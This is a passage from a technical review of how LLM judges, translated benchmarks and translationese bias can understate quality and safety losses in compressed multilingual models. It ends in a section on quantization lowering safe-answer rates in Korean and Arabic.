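*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of GPT-4 as a multilingual judge. A GPT-4 writing tool drafted, continued and summarized documents in English and eight other languages. Three people rated each of the roughly 7,300 texts, and GPT-4 rated the same texts with similar instructions. Both used a scale from 0 to 2 for questions such as whether a text would sound right to a native speaker.

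GPT-4 gave most texts a 2, even when human raters gave lower scores or disagreed with one another. In Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese, the raters disagreed about 26% of the time, and in those cases GPT-4 almost never gave a 0 or a 1.

GPT-4 agreed with the raters least in Japanese. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the raters matched one another at 0.91, but GPT-4 matched their majority verdict at only 0.78. In German, both figures were 0.93. Script doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Czech, which uses the Latin alphabet, had a slightly larger gap (0.89 against 0.82) than Chinese (0.89 against 0.83).

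Even the high figures are hard to interpret, because most of the texts were good. Suppose people give top marks to 95% of texts, and a judge gives top marks to a random 95% without reading them. They will still agree on 90.5% of the texts. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

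The random judge has a kappa of 0, and a judge that always agrees with people has a kappa of 1. But when nearly all verdicts are the same, a few disagreements can bring kappa close to 0 even if the judge usually agrees with people, so Hada and colleagues relied mainly on simpler measures of agreement.

They also checked whether GPT-4 would lower its score after a program shuffled 10% of a text's words. For documents that the tool had written from a short prompt, none of the Chinese or Japanese scores fell. GPT-4 may have been poor at detecting garbled text in these languages, or, as the researchers suggest, flexible word order may have made the shuffling less harmful. The test could also be at fault, because a program that splits text at spaces would have found almost nothing to shuffle.

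### Comparing two answers or scoring one

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma et al., 2024) collected 90,000 human judgments in ten Indian languages, all written in non-Latin scripts. Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language about health, finance and local culture, and between 12 and 20 models answered them. Three people compared each pair of answers and scored each answer separately. GPT-4 did both tasks too. The table shows how well the verdicts agreed, measured by kappa.

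| | Comparing two answers | Scoring one answer |
|---|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 with people | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 with people, cultural questions | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 with people, health and finance | 0.55 | 0.37 |

When comparing two answers, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another. This slightly overstates GPT-4's agreement, because the researchers compared it with the majority opinion of three people, which is steadier than any one person's opinion. When scoring single answers, people agreed with one another only a little less, but GPT-4's agreement with them fell by more than a third.

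LLM judging was weakest in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi for comparisons, and in Bengali and Odia for single scores. Bengali has far more text online than Odia, so a shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation.

Individual errors partly averaged out when the researchers ranked the models. Rankings from GPT-4's comparisons put about 88% of model pairs in the same order as rankings from people's comparisons. For rankings based on single scores, the figure was about 83% overall and 72% in Bengali.

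GPT-4 usually scored individual answers too high. It missed invented facts that people caught, and the researchers found examples where it overlooked grammar mistakes. It also called fewer ties than people did. When both answers in a pair contained invented facts, people chose a winner 53% of the time and GPT-4 chose one 87% of the time. A compressed model and its original will often make the same mistake, and forcing a choice between two equally bad answers adds noise.

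The study included no Latin-script languages, so it can't show whether script affects a judge's accuracy. Its models ranged from GPT-4o to the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A model and its 4-bit version usually differ far less, so a judge would probably agree with people less often when comparing them.

### Identical answers in different languages

A judge's verdict should depend on what an answer says, not on its language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this by giving five judges the same correct answers in up to 18 languages per task and 25 overall. They report an average kappa of about 0.3 between a judge's verdicts in different languages, but the figures in their main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge.

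Some of these low figures make the problem look worse than it is. On a reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers, yet its kappa across languages was only 0.14. Because it rejected so few, its verdicts in any two languages must have matched about 96% of the time. Math was a more serious weakness, since even GPT-4o rejected 15% of the correct solutions.

Larger judges weren't reliably more consistent, and neither was a model trained specifically for multilingual use. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades helped a little. But Fu and Liu used only correct answers, so their results don't show whether a judge would notice that an answer had become worse.

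Zhou and colleagues had four LLM judges and four reward models score flawed answers in 23 languages. They took the worse answer from each pair in an English benchmark that human translators had translated into the other 22 languages.

The LLM judges' average score on a five-point scale ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. The ten non-Latin-script languages averaged 3.45, and the 13 Latin-script languages averaged 3.28. Chinese had the lowest score of the non-Latin-script languages, and only two Latin-script languages, Vietnamese and Turkish, scored higher than it.

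Resource level was also closely linked to the scores, and languages with a smaller share of web text tended to score higher. For the reward models, the rank correlation between web-text share and score was −0.81, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. Script and resource level overlap in these 23 languages, so the study can't fully separate their effects.

### Does high pairwise accuracy rule out a problem?

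Researchers usually validate a judge by checking how often it ranks the better answer above the worse one. Zhou and colleagues warn that this check can miss differences in how generously judges score. If a judge adds half a point to every Hindi score, its ranking of the Hindi answers doesn't change.

The researchers give the example of a filter that accepts any answer scoring above a fixed threshold. They set the threshold so that half of all answers across the 23 languages would pass, then counted how many passed in each language. With reward models, the gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates by language was 20 percentage points on reasoning questions and 43 on difficult chat prompts. One reward model accepted 23% of the safety answers in English and 67% of the same answers in Ukrainian.

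Only one of the eight judges averaged more than 90% pairwise accuracy, although the abstract reports accuracy above 90% for the judges. The other seven averaged between 80% and 89%. The researchers also counted a judge as correct if it gave both answers the same score, which raises these figures for judges that score in whole numbers.

Accuracy also varied between languages. The table shows average accuracy on the chat and safety questions for nine of the languages, and the LLM judges' average scores for the worse answers.

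| Language | Average score, LLM judges | Pairwise accuracy, LLM judges | Pairwise accuracy, reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.25 | 86% | 94% |
| French | 3.23 | 85% | 89% |
| Spanish | 3.24 | 84% | 89% |
| Turkish | 3.41 | 84% | 85% |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 83% | 84% |
| Japanese | 3.46 | 82% | 85% |
| Korean | 3.46 | 81% | 87% |
| Hindi | 3.71 | 82% | 84% |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 79% | 80% |

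The judges were generally less accurate in the languages where they gave bad answers higher scores. Reward models ranked the answers wrongly about 6% of the time in English, 11% in French and 20% in Hebrew. One of them was right on 97% of English chat questions but only 56% of Hebrew ones, barely better than guessing.

So besides adding a constant to every score, the judges were worse at telling good answers from bad in some languages, and that could hide a loss. But the answers were translations, and translating them may have removed some of the differences between the better and worse answer.

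### Why might unfamiliar languages score higher?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge's uncertainty about a language raises, rather than lowers, the scores it gives. A judge that can only roughly distinguish good Hindi from bad, for example, would apply a less strict standard and so give an answer a higher score.

The evidence fits this idea when whole languages are compared. Languages whose text was harder to predict had higher average scores across the reward models, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was weaker when each model and type of question was tested separately, averaging 0.38, and it was −0.66 in one case.

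Uncertainty also didn't fully explain the difference between languages. In 15 of 16 tests, an answer's language still helped predict its score after the researchers controlled for how hard the text was to predict. Language and predictability together never explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

Uncertainty explains the inflated scores least well when answers in the same language are compared. If uncertainty raised scores, the Hindi answers that were hardest to predict should have scored higher than other Hindi answers. On chat questions, three of the four reward models tended to score the harder-to-predict answers lower. The inflation therefore seems to apply to a language as a whole, and the researchers haven't established what causes it.

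### Judges that use only the middle of the scale

Small LLM judges can do very badly in a language they barely know, as they did in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia written in Cyrillic. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) had six models write Bashkir texts. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored the texts from 1 to 5, and three native speakers scored 100 of them.

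The table shows the range of the six models' average scores. The last column is the rank correlation between the judges' and speakers' scores for individual texts.

| Criterion | Native speakers | LLM judges | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1.16–2.94 | 2.13–2.89 | 0.46 |
| Coherence | 1.22–3.09 | 1.89–2.44 | 0.33 |
| Correct Bashkir | 1.70–3.82 | 2.16–2.66 | 0.16 |

Across all three criteria, the speakers' averages ranged from 1.16 to 3.82 and the judges' from 1.89 to 2.89. The judges' range was 43% as wide as the speakers' on grammar and 24% as wide on whether the text was correct Bashkir, where the correlation was not statistically significant.

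The judges even scored the wrong model higher on that last criterion. They gave GPT-2 base, a small model from 2019, a score of 2.66 and YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, a much larger Russian model, 2.56. The speakers gave them 2.33 and 3.82. A judge that misses a gap of about 1.5 points is unlikely to detect the smaller changes that compression causes.

Arabov and Khaybullina also warn against pairwise judging, because it ranked Mistral-7B above YandexGPT, while speakers ranked them the other way around. That evidence is thin, since Mistral won 18 of its 34 comparisons, YandexGPT won 16 of its 36, and both tied the rest. The same judges correctly ranked both models far above GPT-2 base, which won one comparison and lost 23.

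### Which errors cancel out?

A simple formula helps to separate the errors that hide a loss from those that don't:

judge's score = generosity + stretch × quality + random error

Generosity is a constant that the judge adds to the score of every answer in a language. Stretch is 1 if the judge uses the full scale and less than 1 if it squeezes its scores together. When the same judge scores a model before and after compression, generosity cancels out of the difference between the two scores.

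Suppose native speakers would give a model's Hindi answers an average of 3.5 before compression and 3.0 after. A judge that adds half a point to both scores gives 4.0 and 3.5, so the loss is still 0.5. But the relative loss shrinks from 14.3% to 12.5% because the starting score is higher.

A judge's generosity no longer cancels out of the comparison between two versions once scores reach the top of the scale. If the judge gives both versions' answers full marks, as GPT-4 often did in the test by Hada and colleagues, the scores are the same even if one version is worse.

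A squeezed scale makes a loss look smaller. With a stretch of 0.43, the grammar figure from the Bashkir study, a loss of 0.5 appears as about 0.2, and with a stretch of 0.24 it appears as 0.12. If the judge's random errors shrink by the same factor, a large enough test can still detect the loss, but a developer might dismiss it as too small to matter.

Scores may also span a narrower range in some languages than in others. After Zhou and colleagues removed the difference in average scores, the reward models' Hindi scores were still about a fifth less spread out than their English ones. If the gap between the scores for original and compressed answers shrank by the same proportion, an equal loss would look about a fifth smaller in Hindi. The study didn't test this directly.

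When answers must reach a fixed pass mark, the judge's generosity again affects the measured loss. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and answers need a 3 to pass. If compression lowers every score by 0.3, the pass rate falls from 69% to 58%, a loss of 11 points. With a judge that adds half a point to every score, it falls from 84% to 76%, a loss of 8 points. If the average starts at 2.5 instead, the more generous judge shows the larger loss, about 12 points compared with about 10.

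A developer can reduce this problem by setting a separate pass mark for each language. For the reward models, adjusting for each language's average score cut the typical gap in acceptance rates from 33 points to 12. But the filter then has to identify the language correctly. When the researchers put Hindi content inside an English prompt, a language-identification program labeled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. Under the English pass mark, 75% of the answers passed instead of the intended 50%.

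### How random errors shrink a loss

Random errors affect average scores and win rates differently. When a judge scores answers separately, scores that are too high and too low balance out over a large test. When it picks winners, errors pull the win rate toward 50%:

measured win rate = true win rate × (1 − error rate) + (1 − true win rate) × error rate

Take a compressed model that people prefer on 42% of prompts, as in Marchisio and colleagues' Japanese test. If a judge picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, then:

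0.42 × 0.70 + 0.58 × 0.30 = 0.468

The win rate appears to be 46.8%, so a 16% loss looks like a 6.4% loss. The next table shows how the same loss appears at other error rates.

| Judge picks the wrong answer | Measured win rate | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 42.0% | −16.0% |
| 10% of the time | 43.6% | −12.8% |
| 20% | 45.2% | −9.6% |
| 30% | 46.8% | −6.4% |
| 40% | 48.4% | −3.2% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50.0% | 0.0% |

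More prompts would make the measured loss more precise, but it would still be too small. The smaller loss is also harder to distinguish from chance. It takes about 150 prompts to distinguish a win rate of 42% from an even split, and about 940 for a win rate of 46.8%.

Kappa gives a rough estimate of a judge's error rate. If there are no ties and wins and losses are about equally common, the apparent loss is the true loss multiplied by kappa. GPT-4's kappa of 0.49 in the Indian languages would then correspond to an error rate of about 25%, and a 16% loss would appear as about 8%. This calculation assumes the human raters' majority verdict is always right, but the raters often disagreed with one another, so some of the apparent errors may not have been GPT-4's.

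If a judge's error rate differs between languages, equal losses could look unequal. At the error rates that Zhou and colleagues measured for reward models, a 16% loss would appear as about 12.5% in French, 11.3% in Japanese and 9.4% in Hebrew. This only indirectly supports the idea that automatic metrics hide more of the loss in some non-Latin-script languages. The answer pairs in the benchmark they used differ more clearly than a model's answers before and after compression. Error rates for judging compressed models would therefore probably be higher, and the differences between languages could be larger or smaller.

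The formula also assumes that judges' errors are random, which may not be true of real judges. If compression makes a model's Bashkir less natural and a judge can't recognize natural Bashkir, the judge will miss that damage however many prompts it scores. A judge that prefers translated-sounding text might even give the damaged output a higher score. Relying on a single judge, which *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes as widespread, makes such systematic errors harder to discover.

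### The case for LLM judges

An LLM judge's random errors need not be a serious problem. On the hard Command R+ prompts, GPT-4 found slightly more loss than human raters did (12.1% against 10.5%). If the human preferences were correct and GPT-4 had picked the wrong answer 30% of the time, it should have found a loss of about 4.2%.

Chance could explain the difference, but only barely. GPT-4 made 600 comparisons, so its 12.1% has a margin of error of about 8 points. GPT-4 may also have penalized some feature of the compressed model's answers that people didn't mind, and its results for individual languages were erratic. Still, this is the most direct evidence on the question, and it favors LLM judges.

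The weaker results mostly come from older or smaller judges. Hada et al. and Watts et al. both used an early version of GPT-4, and the Bashkir judges were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Today's leading models are far more capable. The judge in *Who Pays More for Safety?* disagreed with native speakers on only about 10% of the pairs where both picked a winner. At that error rate, a 16% loss would still show up as 12.8%.

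More capable judges can still score languages unequally. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers. GPT-4.1-mini's average scores differed by up to 0.6 points between languages. Qwen3-32B's differed by up to 1.3 points on safety questions, where both judges scored Hindi most generously.

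## What do translated tests and translated-sounding text do to the scores?

Translation errors in a benchmark lower a model's score, but they probably hide little of the loss from compression, because the model answers the same faulty questions before and after. A judge that favors translated-sounding text could hide more of that loss, especially in languages with little training text, though nobody seems to have tested this on a compressed model. Translating answers into English before judging them can also remove the awkward wording that native readers notice.

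### Errors in translated questions

Marchisio and colleagues used Google Translate to produce the exam questions behind Command R+'s non-English scores. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) also started with Google Translate for *Global MMLU*, then asked native speakers to correct a sample of the questions. Professional reviewers in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish changed 38.5% of the questions they checked. Volunteers in 11 other languages changed 17.7%, but the researchers warn that this may be because the volunteers had less time. Some edits only smoothed clumsy phrasing, so these figures don't show how many questions had become unanswerable.

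Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, searched for errors in EU20, five English benchmarks that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. Three LLMs proofread each question, which counted as clean if at least two found nothing wrong.

| Benchmark | Task | Clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 72.6% |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 66.3% |
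| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 19.3% |

Between 74% and 88% of errors of meaning were serious, depending on the benchmark. In HellaSwag, 327 of the 10,042 questions had blank answer options in at least one language. Translation quality varied more between benchmarks than between languages. Latvian scored lowest on a trained metric, followed by Estonian and Greek, so using the Latin alphabet did not guarantee a high score. However, Greek and Bulgarian are the only EU20 languages that use other scripts.

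LLMs miss many translation errors. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked the errors in 225 EU20 questions in nine languages, all of which use the Latin alphabet. Models from the same three families that had proofread the full set found fewer than a fifth of these errors, while GPT-5.2 found 44%. In the next part of the study, GPT-5.2 flagged at least one error in about 63% of the questions.

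Some of the errors change what a question asks:

| Language | English | Translation | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Wrong | Faux ("false") | A moral judgment becomes a factual one |
| Danish | shorter distance | kortere tid ("shorter time") | The question is about a different quantity |
| Slovene | feet | metra ("meters") | The expected answer no longer follows |

In each case, a model answered the English question correctly and the translated one incorrectly.

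Thellmann and colleagues estimated the overall effect of translation errors by comparing eight models' answers to 651 translated questions with their answers to the English originals. They adjusted for the language, the benchmark, the model and whether the model had answered correctly in English. Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which LLM had marked the errors. Among questions that the model got right in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of the questions, and the estimated drop on those questions was 6.8 points, which lowers the total score by about 4.3 points.

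These are correlations, and hard questions may also be hard to translate. Adjusting for a single right or wrong answer in English can't fully account for difficulty. But the researchers cite a similar result from Plaza and colleagues, who found that mistranslations in a Spanish version of MMLU reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 6–13%.

Machine translation can also raise a score. Singh and colleagues found that, on questions requiring cultural knowledge, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much higher with machine-translated Yoruba than with human translations. In French, models generally did better with the human translations. The researchers suggest that the models had learned their Yoruba largely from machine translations, so the machine-translated test resembled their training text. Such a test might also miss a decline in a model's grasp of natural Yoruba, but the study didn't include compressed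 models.

### How much of a loss can faulty questions hide?

Suppose a fifth of the questions on a four-option exam are unanswerable, and a model gets 25% of them right by guessing, both before and after compression. On the other questions, its score falls from 70% to 65%. Then:

score before = 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 61

score after = 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 25 = 57

A 5-point loss shows up as 4 points. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of unanswerable questions.

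| Unanswerable questions | Before | After | Loss in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 65.0% | 5.0 | −7.1% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 61.0% | 4.5 | −6.9% |
| 20% | 61.0% | 57.0% | 4.0 | −6.6% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 45.0% | 2.5 | −5.3% |

Faulty questions shrink the relative change in score much less than the loss in points, because they lower the starting score too. Even if half the exam were unanswerable, the relative change would shrink by only about a quarter.

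Most mistranslated questions are still answerable, since translation errors lower a model's accuracy on them by several points rather than reducing it to guessing. For a model that would otherwise score 70%, losing 4.3 points is like having one question in ten become unanswerable. If the model then degraded by 5 points, the test would show a drop of about 4.5.

Translation errors explain very little of the gap between Command R+'s benchmark scores and its human ratings. Its Japanese exam score fell by 2.5%. If a fifth of the questions had been unanswerable, the drop on the rest would have been 2.7%, still far below the 16.0% drop that human raters reported.

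The calculation assumes that compression doesn't change the score on faulty questions, but that score could rise or fall. When a mistranslation changes the correct answer, a good model that answers the new question correctly is marked wrong. A damaged model might pick the expected option by luck, which would hide some of its loss on other questions. A compressed model may also do worse on clumsily worded questions, which would make the measured loss larger.

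Thellmann and colleagues estimated how the eight models would have scored without translation errors and found almost the same ranking. But their regression includes only one effect of translation errors, shared by all the models, so removing it could hardly have changed the order. The stable ranking is therefore little evidence that the errors affect all models alike and cancel out of a before-and-after comparison. It is still unknown whether mistranslations hurt a compressed model more than its original.

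### Do judges prefer translated-sounding text?

Translationese in a model's own answers is a different problem. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o favors translationese. They chose ten languages from each of three resource levels and took 200 examples per language from Belebele, a reading test. They paired each human-written text with a back-translated version, made by machine-translating the text into another language and back. The two versions differed in length by no more than 5%. GPT-4o compared each pair twice, once in each order.

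The researchers measured the bias as follows:

bias severity = pairs where the judge chose the machine text both times / pairs where the judge made the same choice both times

Suppose the judge makes the same choice both times on 160 of 200 pairs, and picks the machine text in 48 of those 160. The bias severity is 48/160, or 0.30. The other 40 pairs don't count, because the judge's choice depended on the order.

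GPT-4o's bias was smallest in well-resourced languages and much larger in poorly resourced ones. Some of that rise could come from an inability to tell the texts apart rather than a preference for translationese. The bias score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the machine text, so a judge that couldn't read the language and chose at random would score about 0.5. Only a higher score means that the judge favored the machine text overall. A judge with a score of 0.30 still chose the human text 70% of the time.

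The texts are also an imperfect test of prose shaped by English. Some of the "human" texts may be careful translations. In the paper's Chinese examples, the machine versions replace everyday words with bookish ones, such as 乃 for 是 ("is") and 光阴 for 时间 ("time"), which makes them sound stilted but not particularly English.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations besides poor reading. One is closeness to English. Each layer of a model represents the text it processes as a list of numbers, and the researchers measured how similar those numbers were to the average for English text. The closer the machine text was to English compared with the human text, the more often it won.

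The other explanation is predictability. The researchers gave a model the English translation of each text and measured the original's surprisal per token, which is lower for text that is easier to predict. If the machine text scores 2.0 and the human text 2.5, the machine-to-human ratio is 0.8, so the machine text is easier to predict. Machine texts that won tended to have lower ratios than those that lost. Most of the reward models Zhou and colleagues tested also favored more predictable answers to chat questions.

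Both patterns are correlations. The researchers suspect they come from training, because models learn first from mostly English text and then often from translated or synthetic text in other languages. AI companies publish too little about their training data for the researchers to confirm this.

### A judge trained to ignore translationese

Ordinary fine-tuning lets a judge use any cue that helps it pick the right answer, including misleading ones. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the two cues with DIBJudge, a judge they built from the small open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

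DIBJudge splits its representation of a text into two parts. It uses only the first part to reach a verdict. The second part collects information about closeness to English and predictability, and the judge discards it after training. Training minimizes the sum of four penalties:

total penalty = verdict errors + β × information in the first part + γ × errors in predicting the two cues from the second part + λ × overlap between the parts

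The β term limits the first part to the information needed for a verdict. The γ term draws the unwanted cues into the second part, and the λ term discourages copies of them in the first. The researchers set β, γ and λ to balance these aims.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DIBJudge reduced bias severity by an average of 80% on Belebele, 56% on open-ended instructions and 75% on news summaries, without losing accuracy. The reduction was largest in low-resource languages. In the table, the base model is Qwen3-8B without further training, and mR3 is an earlier judge trained from the same model on the same data.

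| How often the judge picks the better answer | Base model | mR3 | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 languages (M-RewardBench) | 86.1% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| 18 languages (MM-Eval) | 82.2% | 85.3% | 87.5% |
| English (RewardBench) | 88.8% | 90.1% | 91.0% |

DIBJudge's scores also correlated less with answer length, although its training didn't target length. The correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.55 after ordinary fine-tuning.

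But the machine texts in all three bias tests came from back-translation, so DIBJudge may be less good at handling the stiff phrasing that a model produces when it writes directly in Japanese or Zulu.

### Could a judge miss a drift toward translationese?

Compression might make a model's writing in other languages read more like a translation from English, particularly if the developer calibrates the compression only on English text. Native readers would then prefer the original model's writing, while an automatic judge that gives translationese higher scores would understate the damage or even count it as an improvement.

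Suppose compression makes 20 of a model's 100 answers stiffer, and native readers prefer the original model's version of all 20. If they split evenly on the other 80, the compressed model wins 40 comparisons instead of the 50 expected from equal models, a relative change of −20%. A judge with a bias severity of 0.1 would choose two of the 20 stiff answers, which would shrink the measured change to −16%. With a severity of 0.4, it would choose eight, and the measured change would be only −4%.

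If the severity is 0.1 in a well-resourced language and 0.4 in a poorly resourced one, automatic judging would understate the same damage far more in the second language. This would support the claim that metrics understate the loss more in some languages than in others, but the difference would depend on resource level rather than script. Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, would be at greater risk than Japanese.

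No published study appears to have tested this on a compressed or otherwise degraded model. Zhang and colleagues compared human text with machine text, not one model's answers before and after a change. It also seems that no one has measured whether compression makes answers sound more translated.

The Command R+ ratings show no sign of this bias. On the hard Japanese prompts, the drop was almost as large in GPT-4's ratings as in the human ratings. But Japanese is well resourced, so the bias should be small there.

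### Translating answers before judging them

Because LLM judges tend to be most reliable in English, some researchers translate answers into English before scoring them. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, a study of 11 models and eight languages. The models commented on government actions that restrict people's rights, such as compulsory national service. GPT-4.1 then rated the English version of each answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

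To check the method, the researchers had another model, Gemma 3 27B, rate answers both in translation and in the original language. For better-resourced languages, the two sets of ratings were similar in most model-language combinations. But in Zulu, the translated answers received higher ratings on average, and more ratings at the extremes. The translated ratings therefore make the models seem to endorse restrictions in Zulu more than the original-language ratings do.

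Samway and colleagues think translation may have removed some of the meaning. That is plausible, but Gemma may also have misread the original Zulu. No Zulu speaker rated the answers, so the comparison shows that the two methods disagree but not which is right.

The researchers also translated their English scenarios into each language and back, then compared the results with the originals. On a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is a perfect match, Zulu averaged 0.81 and the other six languages between 0.92 and 0.96. Zulu uses the Latin alphabet, while the higher-scoring languages included Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Russian, which use other scripts.

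Translations that score high on this check can still contain mistakes. One scenario describes a hurricane that leaves much of a country "without power". The Chinese version uses 权力, which means political power, not electricity. Translating 权力 back into English gives "power" again, which hides the mistake. The Romanian version of the same scenario says that surveillance causes crime ("determină") instead of "deters" it, yet Romanian averaged 0.94.

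Translation can repair a model's mistakes in the same way. The Japanese sentence 本を三個買いました uses the wrong counting word for books, and a native reader would notice at once. In English it becomes "I bought three books", which is correct. Translation would also hide a mix of polite and casual verb endings. If compression makes a model's Japanese clumsier in ways like these, a judge that reads only English translations will detect little or no loss. It could still catch a wrong date or bad advice, because translation usually preserves those errors.

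### What translated prompts leave out

Translating a test doesn't change its subject matter. Singh and colleagues had 200 people review 2,850 of the original English MMLU questions, and 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions tied to one culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 4% South Asian culture. Of those tied to one region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Moral Scenarios, one of the test's subjects, covers moral standards in the US, so anyone answering the Hindi version has to apply American standards.

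The choice of questions can affect how models rank. When the researchers ranked 14 models on the culturally specific questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank, compared with 3.4 on the remaining questions. Subject matter may explain part of this, since 56% of the culturally specific questions come from the humanities and only 10% of the rest do.

The human ratings of Command R+ have the same limitation, because the prompts came from English originals and the easier Japanese and Korean ones avoided local topics. If compression had damaged the model's knowledge of Korean pension rules or its ability to write a formal Japanese letter of apology, the raters would probably not have seen the damage.

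Local knowledge could be especially fragile, because much of it appears only rarely in training text, and pruning did more damage to infrequent sentences in a study that Marchisio and colleagues cite. It is unknown whether quantization has a similar effect on local knowledge. Testing this would require prompts originally written in the language, and probably human raters, since GPT-4 was a weaker judge of cultural questions in the Indian languages.

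## Do safety tests miss losses too?

Compression can make a model less safe in Korean or Arabic while its English safety results barely change, so a developer who tests only in English can miss the loss. Automatic tests in Korean and Arabic detect the loss but may understate it, because LLM judges sometimes approve harmful answers that people reject. Judges and people disagree more in some languages than in others, and script explains at most part of this variation.

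### Harmful requests in three languages

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) compressed Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in five ways. GPTQ and AWQ stored the weights in 4 bits. SmoothQuant, FP8 and LLM.int8() stored both weights and activations in 8 bits.

The researchers then gave each version 315 harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, three times. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, labeled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. Refusals and harmless answers counted as safe, while nonsense and irrelevant text counted as invalid. The table shows the share of safe answers for the original models and the 4-bit versions, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

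| Model | Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Original | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| | GPTQ | 93.4% (+0.5) | 43.9% (−7.0) | 55.8% (−1.4) |
| | AWQ | 93.7% (+0.7) | 45.3% (−5.6) | 56.0% (−1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| | GPTQ | 78.7% (−4.6) | 6.9% (−8.4) | 15.3% (−16.5) |
| | AWQ | 80.6% (−2.6) | 9.6% (−5.6) | 24.7% (−7.2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
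| | GPTQ | 87.0% (−0.1) | 74.5% (−6.8) | 72.3% (−9.1) |
| | AWQ | 87.7% (+0.6) | 80.2% (−1.1) | 77.6% (−3.8) |

Qwen is the clearest case because the original model was almost as safe in Korean and Arabic as in English. Out of 945 answers in each language, the GPTQ version gave one fewer safe answer in English, 64 fewer in Korean and 86 fewer in Arabic.

All six 4-bit versions became less safe in both Korean and Arabic, while three of them improved slightly in English. The average loss was 0.9 points in English, 5.7 in Korean and 6.5 in Arabic. The 8-bit versions lost much less, averaging 0.1 points in English, 1.1 in Korean and 1.5 in Arabic, excluding one version of Gemma that produced only nonsense. Among the 8-bit versions, Qwen with LLM.int8() gave safe answers slightly more often in all three languages, and Gemma improved in Arabic with both FP8 and LLM.int8(). With only 315 requests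 per language, changes of a point or two could easily be chance.

Llama's results are harder to interpret. The original model gave safe answers to only 15.2% of the Korean requests, so it had few safe answers to lose. AWQ removed more than a third of them, compared with about 3% of the English ones. The GPTQ version may also have been faulty, because its accuracy on SafetyBench, an English multiple-choice safety test, fell from 76.5% to 34.7%.

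A developer who tested the AWQ version of Llama only in English could easily have approved it. Its SafetyBench accuracy fell by 0.6 points. On two English sets of harmful requests, it gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the original. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary English instructions rose from 66.8% to 72.1%. The only clear English loss, of 2.6 points, was on the set of requests that the researchers also used in Korean and Arabic.

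These results support the claim that some languages lose more. They don't show that automatic tests miss more of the loss in those languages, because the automatic test found it once the researchers ran the test in Korean and Arabic.

They also can't show whether script is the cause, because English was the only Latin-script language in the safety comparison. Al Hakim and colleagues did test for social bias in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet. English scores changed least after compression, which suggests a difference between English and other languages regardless of script. But the changes were tiny, and on another bias test French scores changed less than English ones. The researchers also kept each method's original calibration text, so calibrating on English could explain part of the gap.

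### Protecting the weights that matter for safety

Al Hakim and colleagues propose a fix called critical weight protection. It keeps the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and compresses the rest. To find the safety weights, the researchers ran 128 harmful requests through the model and measured how steeply its error changed when each weight changed slightly. They squared these values and averaged them to get the weight's sensitivity, then did the same with ordinary instructions:

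safety score = sensitivity on harmful requests − β × sensitivity on ordinary instructions

A weight with a high score matters more for harmful requests than for general use. The researchers set β to 1, calculated a similar score for fairness and added the two scores. They then kept the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and compressed the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The next table shows the share of safe answers.

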